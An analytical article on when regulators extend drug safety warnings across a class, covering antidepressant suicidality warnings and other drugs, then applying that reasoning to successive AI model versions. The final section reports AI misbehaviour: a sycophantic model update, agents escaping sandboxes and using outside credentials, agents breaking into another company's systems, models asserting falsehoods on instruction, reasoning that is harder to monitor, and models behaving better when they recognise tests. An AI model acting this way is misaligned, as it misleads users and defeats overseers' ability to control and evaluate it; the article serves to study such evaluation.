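The calculation uses the FDA's pooled ratio as the class average, which makes the probabilities for larger spreads somewhat too high. Even so, with four events, the drug's estimated risk is almost the same as an untested drug's. If the spread is small or moderate, the drug probably shares the risk despite its reassuring result. The advisers had no good estimate of the spread, and the differences that Laughren could not explain were a reason not to assume it was small.

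Two of the nine drugs, nefazodone and bupropion, had no events. How reassuring that is depends on the background risk. If 2% of patients would become suicidal without treatment, seeing no events in 100 patients is about eight times as likely with a harmless drug as with one that doubles the risk. If the background risk is 0.1%, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

The second case may be closer to what happened. Nefazodone's placebo patients had no events either, and its trials excluded people who had attempted suicide. Bupropion's only trial was in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and a child psychiatrist on the committee pointed out that investigators may not have asked much about suicide there.

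In *Do Antidepressants Cause Suicidality in Children?*, Kaizar and Greenhouse later fitted a hierarchical model to the paediatric data. They found an association in trials of SSRIs for major depression but no evidence of one in the remaining trials, and they considered the evidence for a causal link weak. Their result is a reason to doubt that the warning should have covered every drug and use. But finding an association in one group of trials and not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ, especially when one group has few events.

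The steering argument is stronger than the statistical one. If τ is 0.4, exempting the invented drug would have moved patients to a product with a 91% chance of raising the risk. But a uniform warning doesn't distinguish a safer drug from the others, so the safer drug's maker has less reason to pay for a trial that could prove the difference. A label could reduce this problem by separating drugs with an observed harm from drugs for which nobody has ruled it out. One adviser, Delbert Robinson, thought families should hear that the risk was known for some uses and might be better or worse for the rest.

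### Criteria for a class effect

Four kinds of evidence can support extending a harm from some members of a class to the others.

A shared mechanism is the best reason to include a product with no data in the class. SSRIs all bind strongly to the same serotonin transporter, whereas bupropion works differently. However, Goodman noted that a drug's immediate chemical action may matter less than how the nervous system adapts to it over weeks. His working hypothesis was that the drugs had a toxic effect on behaviour, often early in treatment, which could also affect patients without depression. This hypothesis was plausible enough to justify caution about bupropion, but nobody had established it.

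The effect should also point in the same direction across products. It need not be significant for each one, since small trials often miss a real effect. Gibbons thought the paediatric results were small but consistent, while Laughren stressed the differences in a memo. A class average can be well above 1 even if a few members cause most of the harm, so an assessor should check whether the result holds when each product is left out in turn.

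If the harm becomes more common at higher doses of several products, the products themselves are more likely to be the cause. Assessors have to compare equally strong doses, or a drug may look safer only because doctors prescribe it at weaker doses. The antidepressant case had a gap here. Goodman mentioned drug levels only as one of several possible contributing factors.

Finally, there should be no credible exception. A product is a credible exception if its trials enrolled similar patients, monitored them for the harm equally carefully and were large enough to rule out an effect of the size seen elsewhere. If a drug's observed risk ratio were exactly 1, its trials would need about 17 events in each group to rule out a ratio of 1.95, which means about 850 patients per group at an event rate of 2%. Neither bupropion nor nefazodone had trial data close to that size.

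Fluoxetine did not meet the second condition. Richard Malone, another adviser, suggested that TADS found a risk because its investigators had looked for suicidality more systematically than those in earlier trials. *Duty to Warn*, a later defence of the warning, examines a claim that trials of fluoxetine in young people showed no added risk.

A drug can also differ from the rest of its class in benefit but not in harm. Britain's regulator judged that fluoxetine was the only one of these drugs whose benefits outweighed its risks for depressed children. *Safety of antidepressants commonly used in 6–17-year-old children and adolescents* reports that fluoxetine and escitalopram are the only antidepressants approved in the US for depression in young people. Both still carry the boxed warning.

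### The class of patients

The advisers also asked the FDA to look for the same harm in adults. Stone and colleagues collected 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. Suicidality was very rare among people taking the drugs for non-psychiatric conditions, so the main analysis used the 77,207 participants with psychiatric disorders. Overall, their odds of suicidality were slightly lower on a drug than on placebo (odds ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.69 to 1.00), but the effect changed direction with age.

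| Age | Odds ratio, suicidal thoughts or behaviour | Odds ratio, suicidal behaviour alone | Change in cases of thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) | +5.3 |
| 25–64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 1.03 (0.68–1.58) | −1.5 |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) | −6.3 |

The increase in young adults is uncertain on its own, since the interval for the main outcome just includes 1. The difference between age groups is better established. The odds ratio for people under 25 was about twice that for older adults (95% interval for the ratio 1.26 to 3.34), and Stone and colleagues had planned to examine young adults because of the results in children. Rudorfer's objection that drug patients merely had more chances to report suicidal thoughts doesn't easily explain why the increase would occur mainly in the young, or why it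 would be larger for suicidal behaviour than for thoughts.

The overall odds ratio therefore depended on the ages of the patients in the trials. Only about a tenth of the psychiatric patients were under 25, and the drugs were associated with 1.3 fewer cases per 1,000 patients overall. If half had been under 25, the same age-specific results would have given about 1.7 more cases per 1,000. An assessor who looked only at the pooled result for adults would have concluded that the harm in children did not extend to anyone over 18.

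Stone and colleagues suggest that the drugs have two effects, promoting suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some patients and relieving the depression behind them in others. An odds ratio near 1 could then mean that the two effects cancel out, not that the drug has no effect. This would also fit the finding that the largest increases were in young adults with psychiatric disorders other than depression, who may benefit less from relief of depression.

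Differences between drugs were harder to establish. Tests found no clear differences between drug classes, but some indication of differences among the SSRIs. In adults, the odds ratio was 2.44 for escitalopram and 0.51 for sertraline. A standard calculation from the six published SSRI results gives a spread of about 0.4 on the log scale, the middle value in the earlier table. A hierarchical model with that spread would lower escitalopram's ratio to about 1.4 and raise sertraline's to about 0.7. A comment quoted by Medical News Today went further, saying the risk "varies greatly between individual drugs".

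There may be a smaller class within the SSRIs. Escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up citalopram, and citalopram's odds ratio was also high, at 2.11. Pooling the two drugs gives an odds ratio of about 2.2, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.3. Choosing this pair after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but the chemistry makes it a reasonable group to test in new data.

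In December 2006 the advisers agreed that the risk in young adults approached that in children. They recommended extending the warning to young adults, as *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts* reports, and in 2007 the FDA extended it to ages 18 to 24 while keeping the class of drugs the same. *Safe use of SSRIs in young adults* reports that, because of concern about falling prescriptions, the new text also mentioned the benefits of treating depression and the risk of suicide if it goes untreated.

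### Costs on both sides

Goodman opened the 2004 meeting by saying it was equally unbearable to think that he might prescribe a drug that contributed to a child's suicide and that he might not do enough to prevent one. FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004) records this as the essence of the dilemma.

Regulators usually treat missing a class harm as a worse error than issuing a false warning. Laughren told the committee that, as he read the regulations, a safety warning requires less certainty than a claim that a drug works. But a lower standard of proof still has to stop somewhere, and where it should stop depends on the costs. A warning is worthwhile if

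p × B > C

Here p is the probability that the drug shares the harm, B is the value of the harm a warning would prevent if the drug does share it, and C is the value of the treatment patients forgo because of the warning.

The benefit of antidepressants varies with the disorder. NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* summarises 27 paediatric trials, mostly of SSRIs. In major depression, 61% of patients improved on a drug and 50% on placebo. In anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder, the figures were 69% and 39%.

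Suppose a drug that shares the harm causes 20 extra cases of suicidality per 1,000 patients, and a warning prevents half of them through closer monitoring but deters 5% of patients from treatment. Among 1,000 patients with depression, 50 go untreated because of the warning, and between five and six of them miss an improvement from the drug. If preventing one case of suicidality is worth as much as three improvements, the warning is justified when p is above 18%. If the two are worth the same, p has to exceed 55%.

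For the anxiety disorders, the same assumptions give 15 lost improvements and a first threshold of 50%, compared with 18% for depression. The invented drug with two events in each group would still qualify, with a p of 91%. But if the warning deterred 20% of patients with depression instead of 5%, the threshold for depression would rise from 18% to 73%. Under these assumptions, the decision depends at least as much on how doctors and patients react to the warning as on the evidence about a single drug.

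Critics made a similar point at the time. A statement quoted by PBS (2004) warned of a "chilling effect" on appropriate prescribing. Whether that happened is still disputed. Physicians had written about 15 million antidepressant prescriptions for patients under 18 in the previous year, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Black Box Warnings on Antidepressants*. The FDA replied that the warning did not prohibit the drugs and asked doctors to balance the risk against clinical need.

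Regulators can reduce the harm from a false warning by choosing a milder measure. The committee recommended against banning the drugs for children and supported an information sheet for families with every prescription. The chair of the paediatric committee, Joan Chesney, told the Los Angeles Times that the boxed warning should make doctors "think twice". Nearly all the advisers had agreed that the drugs raised the risk, but they voted only 15 to 8 for the boxed warning.

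## Revising or withdrawing a class warning

The FDA meant its boxed warning on antidepressants to make doctors monitor young patients more closely, not to stop them prescribing. Later studies suggest that many doctors prescribed less, while few increased their monitoring. It is much less certain that the loss of treatment led to suicides. Britain has recently added its own boxed warning.

### Less treatment, little extra monitoring

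Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed the evidence for the journal *Health Affairs*. They found 34 studies of outcomes related to depression or suicide and selected the 11 whose designs could detect an abrupt change in an existing trend. The Hospitalist reports the results:

| Outcome | Studies | Change after the warnings |
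|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits for depression and diagnoses | 4 | Fell by 20–45% |
| Antidepressant use | 7 | Fell by 20–50% |
| Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, and suicide deaths | 3 | Rose, after flat or falling trends |
| Monitoring on the FDA's recommended schedule | 1 | Under 5% of young patients, as before |

Only one study measured monitoring, so the reviewers urged caution about that result, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But the result may matter more than the suicide figures. In the earlier example, closer monitoring prevented half of a drug's 20 extra cases of suicidality per 1,000 patients, while the warning deterred 5% of patients from treatment. Without the monitoring, the warning would prevent only the one case expected among the 50 deterred patients, and five or six of them would miss an improvement. Even if the drug certainly caused the harm, the warning would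 then be justified only if preventing one case was worth more than five improvements.

A warning can also have a benefit that none of the outcomes in the review measures directly. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad are former FDA scientists, and Mosholder and Hammad worked on the original evidence. In *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (2026), they say the warning's purpose is to alert doctors that new suicidal thoughts soon after starting treatment may be a reaction to the drug. A doctor who mistakes these thoughts for untreated depression might raise the dose.

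### What an interrupted time series can show

Nobody can randomly assign a nationwide warning, so most of this research uses *interrupted time series*. Researchers fit a trend to the data before the warning and test whether its level or slope changed afterwards:

yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the outcome in month t, T is the month of the warning, and Dₜ is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. b is the slope before the warning, c is the immediate jump, d is the change in slope, and eₜ is random variation.

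The method compares a population with its own past, so stable differences between populations cannot distort the result. Gradual changes, such as the growth of social media, are also unlikely to cause a sudden jump in the month of the warning.

However, the estimated effect depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the warning. Suppose the share of teenagers taking a drug rose by one point a year for three years, from 5% to 8%, then fell to 6% in the year after a warning. Continuing the earlier trend would have given 9%, so the method estimates that the warning reduced use by three points. If use would have levelled off at 8% without the warning, the true reduction is two points.

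The method works better for prescribing than for suicide. Doctors can change their prescribing within weeks, and insurance records cover millions of patients. Suicides are rare, and the longer they take to rise, the more other causes are possible. *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment* (Halsey, 2024) reports that Soumerai and colleagues considered the opioid epidemic, social media and the 2008 recession, and remained confident in their findings.

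### The dispute over suicides

In a 2026 Cato Institute article, Khan and colleagues count 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults since the warning. They want the FDA to move the information to a less prominent part of the label.

Stone and colleagues reply that the timing is wrong. Prescribing to young people fell by about 20% from 2004 to 2007, but over the same period the suicide rate fell by 46% among girls aged 10–14 and by 30% among those aged 15–19. Prescribing had recovered by about 2011, two or three years before the steep rise in suicides among girls began. The warning is therefore a poor explanation for most of the recent deaths.

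But their starting year makes the early fall look larger than it was. In their data, the rate among girls aged 10–14 was 43% lower in 2003 than in 2004, and the 2007 rate was close to the 2003 rate. The FDA had already issued public advisories during 2003, which makes the 2004 peak harder to dismiss. The peak could also be a random fluctuation, because suicide is so rare at that age.

The two sides also disagree about why antidepressant prescribing fell among adults. In 2005 it fell in every age group up to 54. Soumerai and colleagues attribute some of the decline in adult care to the warnings, although these were not aimed at adults. Stone and colleagues point to expiring patents and a cut of about 35% in drug makers' promotional spending. If the warnings did affect adults, adults are a poor comparison group. If patents and promotion explain the decline instead, the warnings did not cause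 all of the decline among the young.

Poisoning is a questionable measure of suicide attempts. An influential 2014 study by Lu and colleagues found about 22% more poisonings with psychiatric drugs among adolescents after the warnings. The study cited earlier research to support using this measure, but *Duty to Warn* notes that two of the researchers it cited replied that it was not a good measure of attempts. The share of young people taking antidepressants had also changed by less than one percentage point. If 1% of adolescents lost treatment and already had ten times the average risk of poisoning, losing treatment would have had to more than triple their risk to raise the overall rate by 22%.

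National trends also can't show whether the people who died were the ones who had gone without treatment. Assuming they were is an example of the *ecological fallacy*, drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. Pies and Dawson (2026) avoid this problem in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* by reviewing 13 studies with data on individual patients. They find an overall protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicides among the young. *Duty to Warn* cites other patient-level studies in which young people on antidepressants had a higher risk of suicide, even after some adjustment for differences between patients. Sicker patients are more likely to receive the drugs, so the adjustment may not have been enough.

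These studies measure the effect of the drugs, not of the warning. Overall, there is good evidence that treatment declined after the warning, but only weak evidence that the decline caused deaths.

### Britain adds a box

In October 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the patient leaflets for antidepressants. It also wants a warning card in or on the medicine box, and doctors will have another leaflet to hand out from 2027. The MHRA (2021) had previously defended its existing headings and bold text, saying it had no evidence that an alternative would communicate the risk better.

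According to MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), the agency acted after patients and families complained that the leaflets did not explain the known risks adequately. It was not responding to a newly discovered risk. An expert group heard from patients and families between May 2024 and July 2025 and considered research published since 2019. The government's medicines advisers then recommended testing the new wording with patients. The MHRA (2026) says it wants to make existing warnings clearer and more prominent, not to discourage people from taking antidepressants.

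The warning again covers the whole class. MHRA's *Antidepressants: use and safety* says there are "no marked differences" in suicidal risk between types of antidepressant. In 2003 the agency's experts had made the weaker claim that there was insufficient evidence of a marked difference. There were also hints of differences among the SSRIs in the FDA's adult analysis.

The new leaflet also says that the risk applies to people of all ages and is highest in those under 25. This may worry older patients more than the evidence justifies, because the FDA's analysis linked the drugs to a lower risk in people aged 65 and over.

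The British and American decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the main US box is in the prescribing information for doctors, while the British one is for patients, and a clearer leaflet doesn't necessarily reduce prescribing. But the FDA didn't intend to reduce treatment either. The MHRA plans to study the effects in a database of patient records, which could show whether monitoring improves and whether fewer patients start treatment.

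### The US warning in late 2026

The FDA's boxed warning was still in force in late 2026. Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*, a patient page current as of July, describes it as in force. In November, *Drug Safety Warnings* (2026), on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, compared it with Canada's warning, which also mentions harm to others. When the 2024 review came out, an FDA spokesperson said the agency generally doesn't comment on specific studies.

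Some of the pressure on the FDA is to add warnings. RAPS's *FDA panel debates label change on SSRI use during pregnancy* reports that several panel members wanted the labels to describe risks in pregnancy, and one of them wanted a boxed warning. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) told the campaign group Public Citizen that it had not yet resolved a petition for stronger warnings about risks to newborns.

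### JAK inhibitors: one trial, three drugs

JAK inhibitors treat inflammatory diseases by blocking enzymes that carry immune signals inside cells. When the FDA approved one of them, tofacitinib, for rheumatoid arthritis in 2012, it required its maker, Pfizer, to run a long safety trial. The trial compared tofacitinib with TNF blockers, an older type of arthritis drug, in 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with at least one risk factor for heart disease.

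Over a median of four years, 3.4% of patients on tofacitinib had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, compared with 2.5% on TNF blockers (hazard ratio 1.33, 95% interval 0.91 to 1.94). Cancer occurred in 4.2% and 2.9% respectively (hazard ratio 1.48, 95% interval 1.04 to 2.09). Pfizer had to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8 for each outcome and failed because both intervals extend above 1.8. The cardiovascular result therefore counted against the drug even though it was not statistically significant.

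In September 2021 the FDA ordered new boxed warnings for tofacitinib and two other JAK inhibitors, baricitinib and upadacitinib. The other two had not been tested in similar trials, but the FDA said they might carry similar risks because they worked in the same way. The order left out ruxolitinib and fedratinib, which doctors were using for blood disorders. The FDA therefore defined the class by both mechanism and use.

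Justifying an exemption for one drug could take more evidence than the FDA needed to extend the warning to other JAK inhibitors. If another JAK inhibitor had the same cardiovascular risk as TNF blockers, a trial would need about 390 cardiovascular events to have an 80% chance of ruling out a hazard ratio of 1.33. The tofacitinib trial had 135. Ruling out a hazard ratio of 1.48 for cancer would take about 200 cases, and that trial had 164.

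### Asthma inhalers: a subgroup leaves

Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) keep the airways open for 12 hours or more. In a large trial that ended in 2003, 13 of 13,176 patients who added the LABA salmeterol to their usual asthma treatment died of asthma, compared with 3 of 13,179 on placebo. The FDA put a boxed warning on salmeterol products, including inhalers that also contained a steroid, and later extended the warning to other LABAs.

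Doctors suspected that the steroid, which treats the underlying inflammation, removed the danger. A 2008 FDA analysis of 110 trials gave some support to this. LABAs were associated with 2.8 extra deaths, intubations or hospital admissions for asthma per 1,000 patients overall, but only 0.25 in trials that assigned a steroid with the LABA. But the interval for the second figure ran from −1.7 to 2.2, so a substantial excess was still possible.

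In 2011 the FDA ordered the makers to run five trials comparing the combination with a steroid alone. Four finished, with about 41,000 patients. A combined analysis covered the four trials in adults and teenagers, including the one that ended early. Serious asthma events occurred in 119 of 18,004 patients on the combination and 108 of 18,006 on the steroid alone. The risk ratio was 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43), and flare-ups were less common with the combination. Only two patients died of asthma, both on the combination, so even these trials had too few deaths to answer the original question about whether the drugs increase them.

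In December 2017, the FDA removed the boxed warning from inhalers that combine a LABA with a steroid but kept it on inhalers with a LABA alone. Breo Ellipta, a newer combination, also lost its warning, although it had not been in the trials the FDA ordered. The FDA had evidence that adding a steroid made several LABAs safer, so it could apply that finding to a similar product.

### GLP-1 drugs: one warning lifted, another added

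On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked makers to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from three weight-loss drugs: Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. These drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The warnings, which were not boxed, reflected experience with other weight-loss products. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026) reports that versions of the drugs approved for diabetes did not carry the warnings.

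The FDA reviewed 91 trials, with 60,338 people on GLP-1 drugs and 47,572 on placebo, and found no increased risk, according to The Washington Times (2026). It also used a large study of insurance claims (epocrates, *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels*, 2026).

How large an increase the trials could rule out depends on how common suicidal thoughts or behaviour were, as well as on the number of patients. If 2 in 1,000 patients in each group had them, the data would rule out an increase of more than about 30%. If only 2 in 10,000 did, the risk could still be more than twice as high on the drugs.

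Ten months later, the FDA ordered a new warning for GLP-1 drugs. *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* (Coffey, 2026) reports that the warning covers 12 products and follows an internal investigation of a rare eye condition. The condition can cause permanent vision loss, according to *GLP-1 drugs getting new labels warning of rare vision-loss condition* (Viviani, 2026). The new warning includes diabetes drugs, so the class is larger for eye damage than it was for suicidality.

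### What it takes to leave a class

An exemption can apply to only one of a drug's warnings. In 2009 the FDA put boxed warnings about psychiatric harm on two drugs for quitting smoking, varenicline and bupropion, and required the makers to run a trial. It removed those warnings in 2016, after the trial of 8,144 adult smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects. But bupropion, which is also an antidepressant, kept the class warning about suicidality in young people, whom the trial had not studied.

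| Class and harm | FDA decision | Main evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAK inhibitors, heart disease and cancer | Extended to two more drugs, 2021 | One trial of tofacitinib, 4,362 patients | 9 years after the FDA required the trial |
| Steroid–LABA inhalers, serious asthma events | Removed, 2017 | Four trials, about 41,000 patients | Nearly 7 years after the order, 14 after the first warning |
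| Smoking drugs, psychiatric harm | Removed, 2016 | One trial, 8,144 patients | 7 years |
| GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, suicidality | Removal requested, 2026 | 91 trials, 107,910 patients | 2 to 11 years after each drug's approval |

A regulator can extend a class warning to a product because it shares a mechanism with the others, but usually needs direct evidence about the product to remove the warning. That evidence has to cover the same harm in the patients the warning is meant to protect, and be precise enough to rule out an increase that would matter. A statistically nonsignificant result isn't enough on its own. A product with no such trial may still lose the warning as part of a subgroup, as Breo Ellipta did, if there is a tested reason why the whole subgroup is safer.

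Drug makers usually have to produce the evidence, and the makers of the inhalers and smoking drugs did so because the FDA ordered it. For the GLP-1 drugs, the FDA could pool trials that makers had mostly run for other purposes. Pooling existing trials is faster if they recorded the harm reliably, which the early antidepressant trials did not.

A trial would need about 70 cases of suicidality to rule out the FDA's original risk ratio of 1.95 with 80% power, assuming the antidepressant doesn't raise the risk. If 2% of young patients became suicidal, the trial would have to enroll 3,500 of them. The trials the FDA ordered for adult asthma patients were all larger than that. But most antidepressants are now sold as generics, so no single maker would gain much from paying for the trial.

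## Testing whether AI model versions are related enough

An assessor who wants to borrow evidence between AI models has to find out what the models have in common. Their names are a poor guide, because two products with different names may run on the same network, and a product can change a great deal and keep its name. The similarity test for devices relies on engineers who know what changed between versions, but for AI usually only the developer knows this.

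### What one model can share with the next

Successive models may have any of these in common:

- the *base model*, which is the network after its first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text
- the training data
- the *post-training* method, meaning the examples and rewards that teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and work as an agent
- safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests
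- the product setting, including the tools the model can use and the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that precede the user's conversation

A developer can change any one of these and leave the rest alone, but it is hard to trace what the change will affect. Engineers can often trace this for a device. Post-training, however, adjusts numbers throughout the network (its *weights*), so nobody can identify the part that produces one kind of harmful answer and show that the update left it untouched.

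In April 2025 a routine update to GPT-4o had a large, unexpected effect. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. As with the Australian influenza vaccine, the harm seems to have come from new and old parts interacting.

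OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. An assessor who borrowed evidence from the previous GPT-4o would have had no sycophancy data from either version to test the assumption that nothing had changed.

### Shared names and shared base models

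Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Tests of the model without safeguards therefore apply to both products, while tests of the safeguards apply only to the product that has them.

Even a single product can contain several models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology. The most relevant safety record for each of those answers is that of the older Opus model that produced it.

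Models that share a base model are more closely related than models that share only a name. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often, but generally only if it had the same base as the first. Preferences did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, despite the shared name, but they did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained from the same initial weights.

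Models that share a base can still behave very differently. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. An assessor who knew only that the two models shared a base and nearly all their training would have judged them very similar.

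One model's benchmark results are easier to predict from another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, agreed more often.

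The larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers, so agreement on a benchmark is weak evidence that two models have a common origin. Such agreement also reflects what models can do, while many safety questions are about what they tend to do, which post-training can change quickly.

### How much recent versions differ

The clearest measurements come from Siren, a test of whether AI agents respect the limits of a *sandbox*, the isolated environment they work in. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 flawed sandboxes, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The instructions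 may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell or permit it to leave the sandbox.

Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November. With about 1,700 scenarios per model, the standard error would be roughly one percentage point for the first rate and less than half a point for the others. These estimates are probably too small, because scenarios in the same sandbox may not be independent. Even if each of the 26 sandboxes counted as only one trial, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 would be about three and a half standard errors.

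The size of the improvement depends on what Anthropic counts. Opus 5.5 and the other newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic classes as misaligned, in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios. On that strictest measure, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. An assessor who compared one model's attempts with another's misaligned use could find a misleading trend.

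OpenAI's models show an equally large change. The company based a test on the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. How much a rate of 0% shows depends on the number of attempts, but the difference from 48% is very large.

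Astra did worse on another outcome, how easily people can monitor its reasoning. It writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was deeply worried that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. An assessor who judged Astra by Sol's record would have been too pessimistic about the first outcome and too optimistic about the second.

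Smaller upgrades can also improve some safety results and worsen others. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. Results on child safety and mental health were about the same. When the models worked as agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow a system prompt's instruction to assert something it knew to be false.

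These comparisons support judging similarity separately for each outcome, as the FDA's engineers do. For AI, however, it's harder to predict which outcomes an update won't affect.

### Predicting the third sandbox rate

Suppose an assessor in October 2026 had wanted to predict how often Mythos 5.2 would use outside credentials or files, knowing only the rates for Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. On the log-odds scale, 39% is −0.45 and 3.3% is −3.38. The average is −1.91, which corresponds to a rate of 13%. The standard deviation of the two values, an estimate of the between-version spread τ, is

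τ = (3.38 − 0.45)/√2 ≈ 2.1

The test is large enough to ignore sampling error here. With two predecessors, the prior for a new version has a variance of τ²(1 + 1/2), which gives a standard deviation of about 2.5. The 95% interval is therefore

−1.91 ± 1.96 × 2.54 = −6.9 to 3.1

Converted back to rates, this range runs from about 0.1% to 95%. Several thousand scenarios on the two predecessors provide as much information about the new model as testing it directly on one or two scenarios.

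Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the spread as known when the assessor estimated it from a single difference. A standard correction replaces 1.96 with 12.7, which widens the interval to nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%.

The Mythos series shows that this danger is real. On the strictest measure, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 25.8% and 12.7%. With the spread treated as known, the same calculation predicts a rate between 5% and 50% for Mythos 5.2, but the measured rate was no higher than 1.6%. This error was harmless, but the calculation could be just as wrong in the other direction.

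Other simple models do no better at October's prediction:

| Method | Central prediction for Mythos 5.2 | 95% interval, spread treated as known |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable versions | 13% | 0.1–95% |
| Chain, starting from Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.01–91% |
| Straight-line trend | 0.2% | cannot be estimated from two points |
| Measured rate | 3.1% | – |

The chain model comes closest because it starts from the latest version. But it is fitted to only one step, from 39% to 3.3%, so it has to allow for another step of that size in either direction.

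Plain exchangeability was also doubtful from the start. Anthropic knew about Mythos 5's behaviour and had reason to correct it, so an informed observer would have expected lower rates in later models. The researchers think training on boundaries, using both examples and rewards, may have helped, but 杨 reports that they haven't fully established the cause.

If Anthropic had confirmed that Mythos 5.2 received the same corrective training as Opus 5.5, the assessor could have dropped Mythos 5 and predicted Mythos 5.2's rate from Opus 5.5 alone. Assuming that the two models typically differ by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the interval would be 1.3–8.3%. This prediction is useful, but the 0.5 comes from a judgement about the training, not from the rates.

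### When models recognise the test

All these comparisons assume that a test measures the same thing in each model. If newer models detect tests more often and behave better when they do, their measured rates of unsafe behaviour will fall even if their behaviour in real use stays the same.

Let r be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises. It misbehaves at rate h₁ when it recognises the test and h₂ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

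h = r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₂

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.4% if it recognises 36% of tests, 5.7% if it recognises 43%, and 0.4% if it recognises 96%. In real use, where the model believes that nobody is testing it, the rate is 10% in all three cases.

Those three recognition rates come from actual models but were measured in different ways. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to look for test awareness inside the models during automated audits, and a judge model scored whether that awareness had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI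 Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Which figure is closer to the truth matters a great deal for Siren, because recognition would have to rise from zero to 92%, or from 50% to 96%, to explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.3%. The audit figures are far too low for that and have risen only slightly. AISI's figure is high enough, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

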